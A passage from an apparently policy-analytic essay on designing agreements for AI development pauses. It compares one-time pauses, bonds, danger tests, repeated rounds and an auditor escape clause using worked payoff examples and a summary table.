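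Irving also questioned whether it is easier to get companies to promise a pause if others pause than to get them to pause outright. To keep a conditional promise, a company has to judge what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and companies rarely act on evidence that ambiguous. The same objection applies to a pause that depends on a danger test, unless the test gives a clear result. It also partly applies to Irving's plan, because the company must still decide when its rivals have had long enough to follow. But the company has already paused by then, so any doubt delays the restart instead of the pause.

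### One pause or many

In a version of the running example without a first pause, if a perfect test triggers a pause only for a grave danger, the developers expect −0.1 × 30 = −3 and the government expects 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the test can't tell a disputed danger from a grave one, the developers expect −9, still well above the −15 they expect from refusing. They can therefore tolerate a much worse test than in the one-time bargain, where they have already lost 10 by the time the news arrives.

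| Design | Later pause happens | Developers expect | Government expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pause, unbacked promise | Always | −40 | 42.5 |
| One pause, bond of 25 | Grave danger | −10.5 | 32.5 |
| No first pause, perfect test | Grave danger | −3 | 10 |
| No first pause, test that can't tell disputed from grave | Disputed or grave danger | −9 | 14 |

The government does worse without the first pause because that pause is worth 25 in the example. With a perfect test, the government does better by waiting than with the bond if the first pause is worth less than 2.5. The pause may have been worth that little in 2023, if Amodei is right.

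The losses from repeated pauses add up, however. Suppose fresh news arrives every year with the same odds. The developers then expect to lose 3 a year under the perfect test. With one initial pause and a bond that the government refills, they lose 10 at the start and 0.5 a year after that. Total losses are equal over four years, and the developers lose more under the test over any longer period. Planning could reduce the difference. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers arrange other work for idle chips and avoid promising release dates.

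The one-time bargain depends on the government's promise to hold back when a danger appears, while a testing scheme depends on the developers' promise to stop, perhaps just after building the best model in the world. Developers have more reason to keep their promise if there will be later rounds, because a company that ignores a failed test can expect its rivals to ignore the next one. If no law backs the scheme and developers stop for only half of grave dangers, the scheme is worth 5 to the government instead of 10.

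Tests also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. A government that has posted a bond can respond to any danger if it is willing to lose the money. Carlsmith would rather have society build the ability to pause AI development in advance, so that it can stop if stronger evidence appears. But he warns that an international system for approving further development might require countries to share algorithms they want to keep secret. Without a way to approve further development, a pause could be hard to end.

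The two sides could also combine the designs, with one pause now, a bond of 25, and an auditor who can excuse the government from paying if a model fails a test for grave dangers. The auditor would act as the outside judge in an escape clause, and the developers would tolerate the same rate of mistakes. But if the auditor missed a grave danger, the government could still order a pause and forfeit the bond, which is much safer than needing the auditor's permission.
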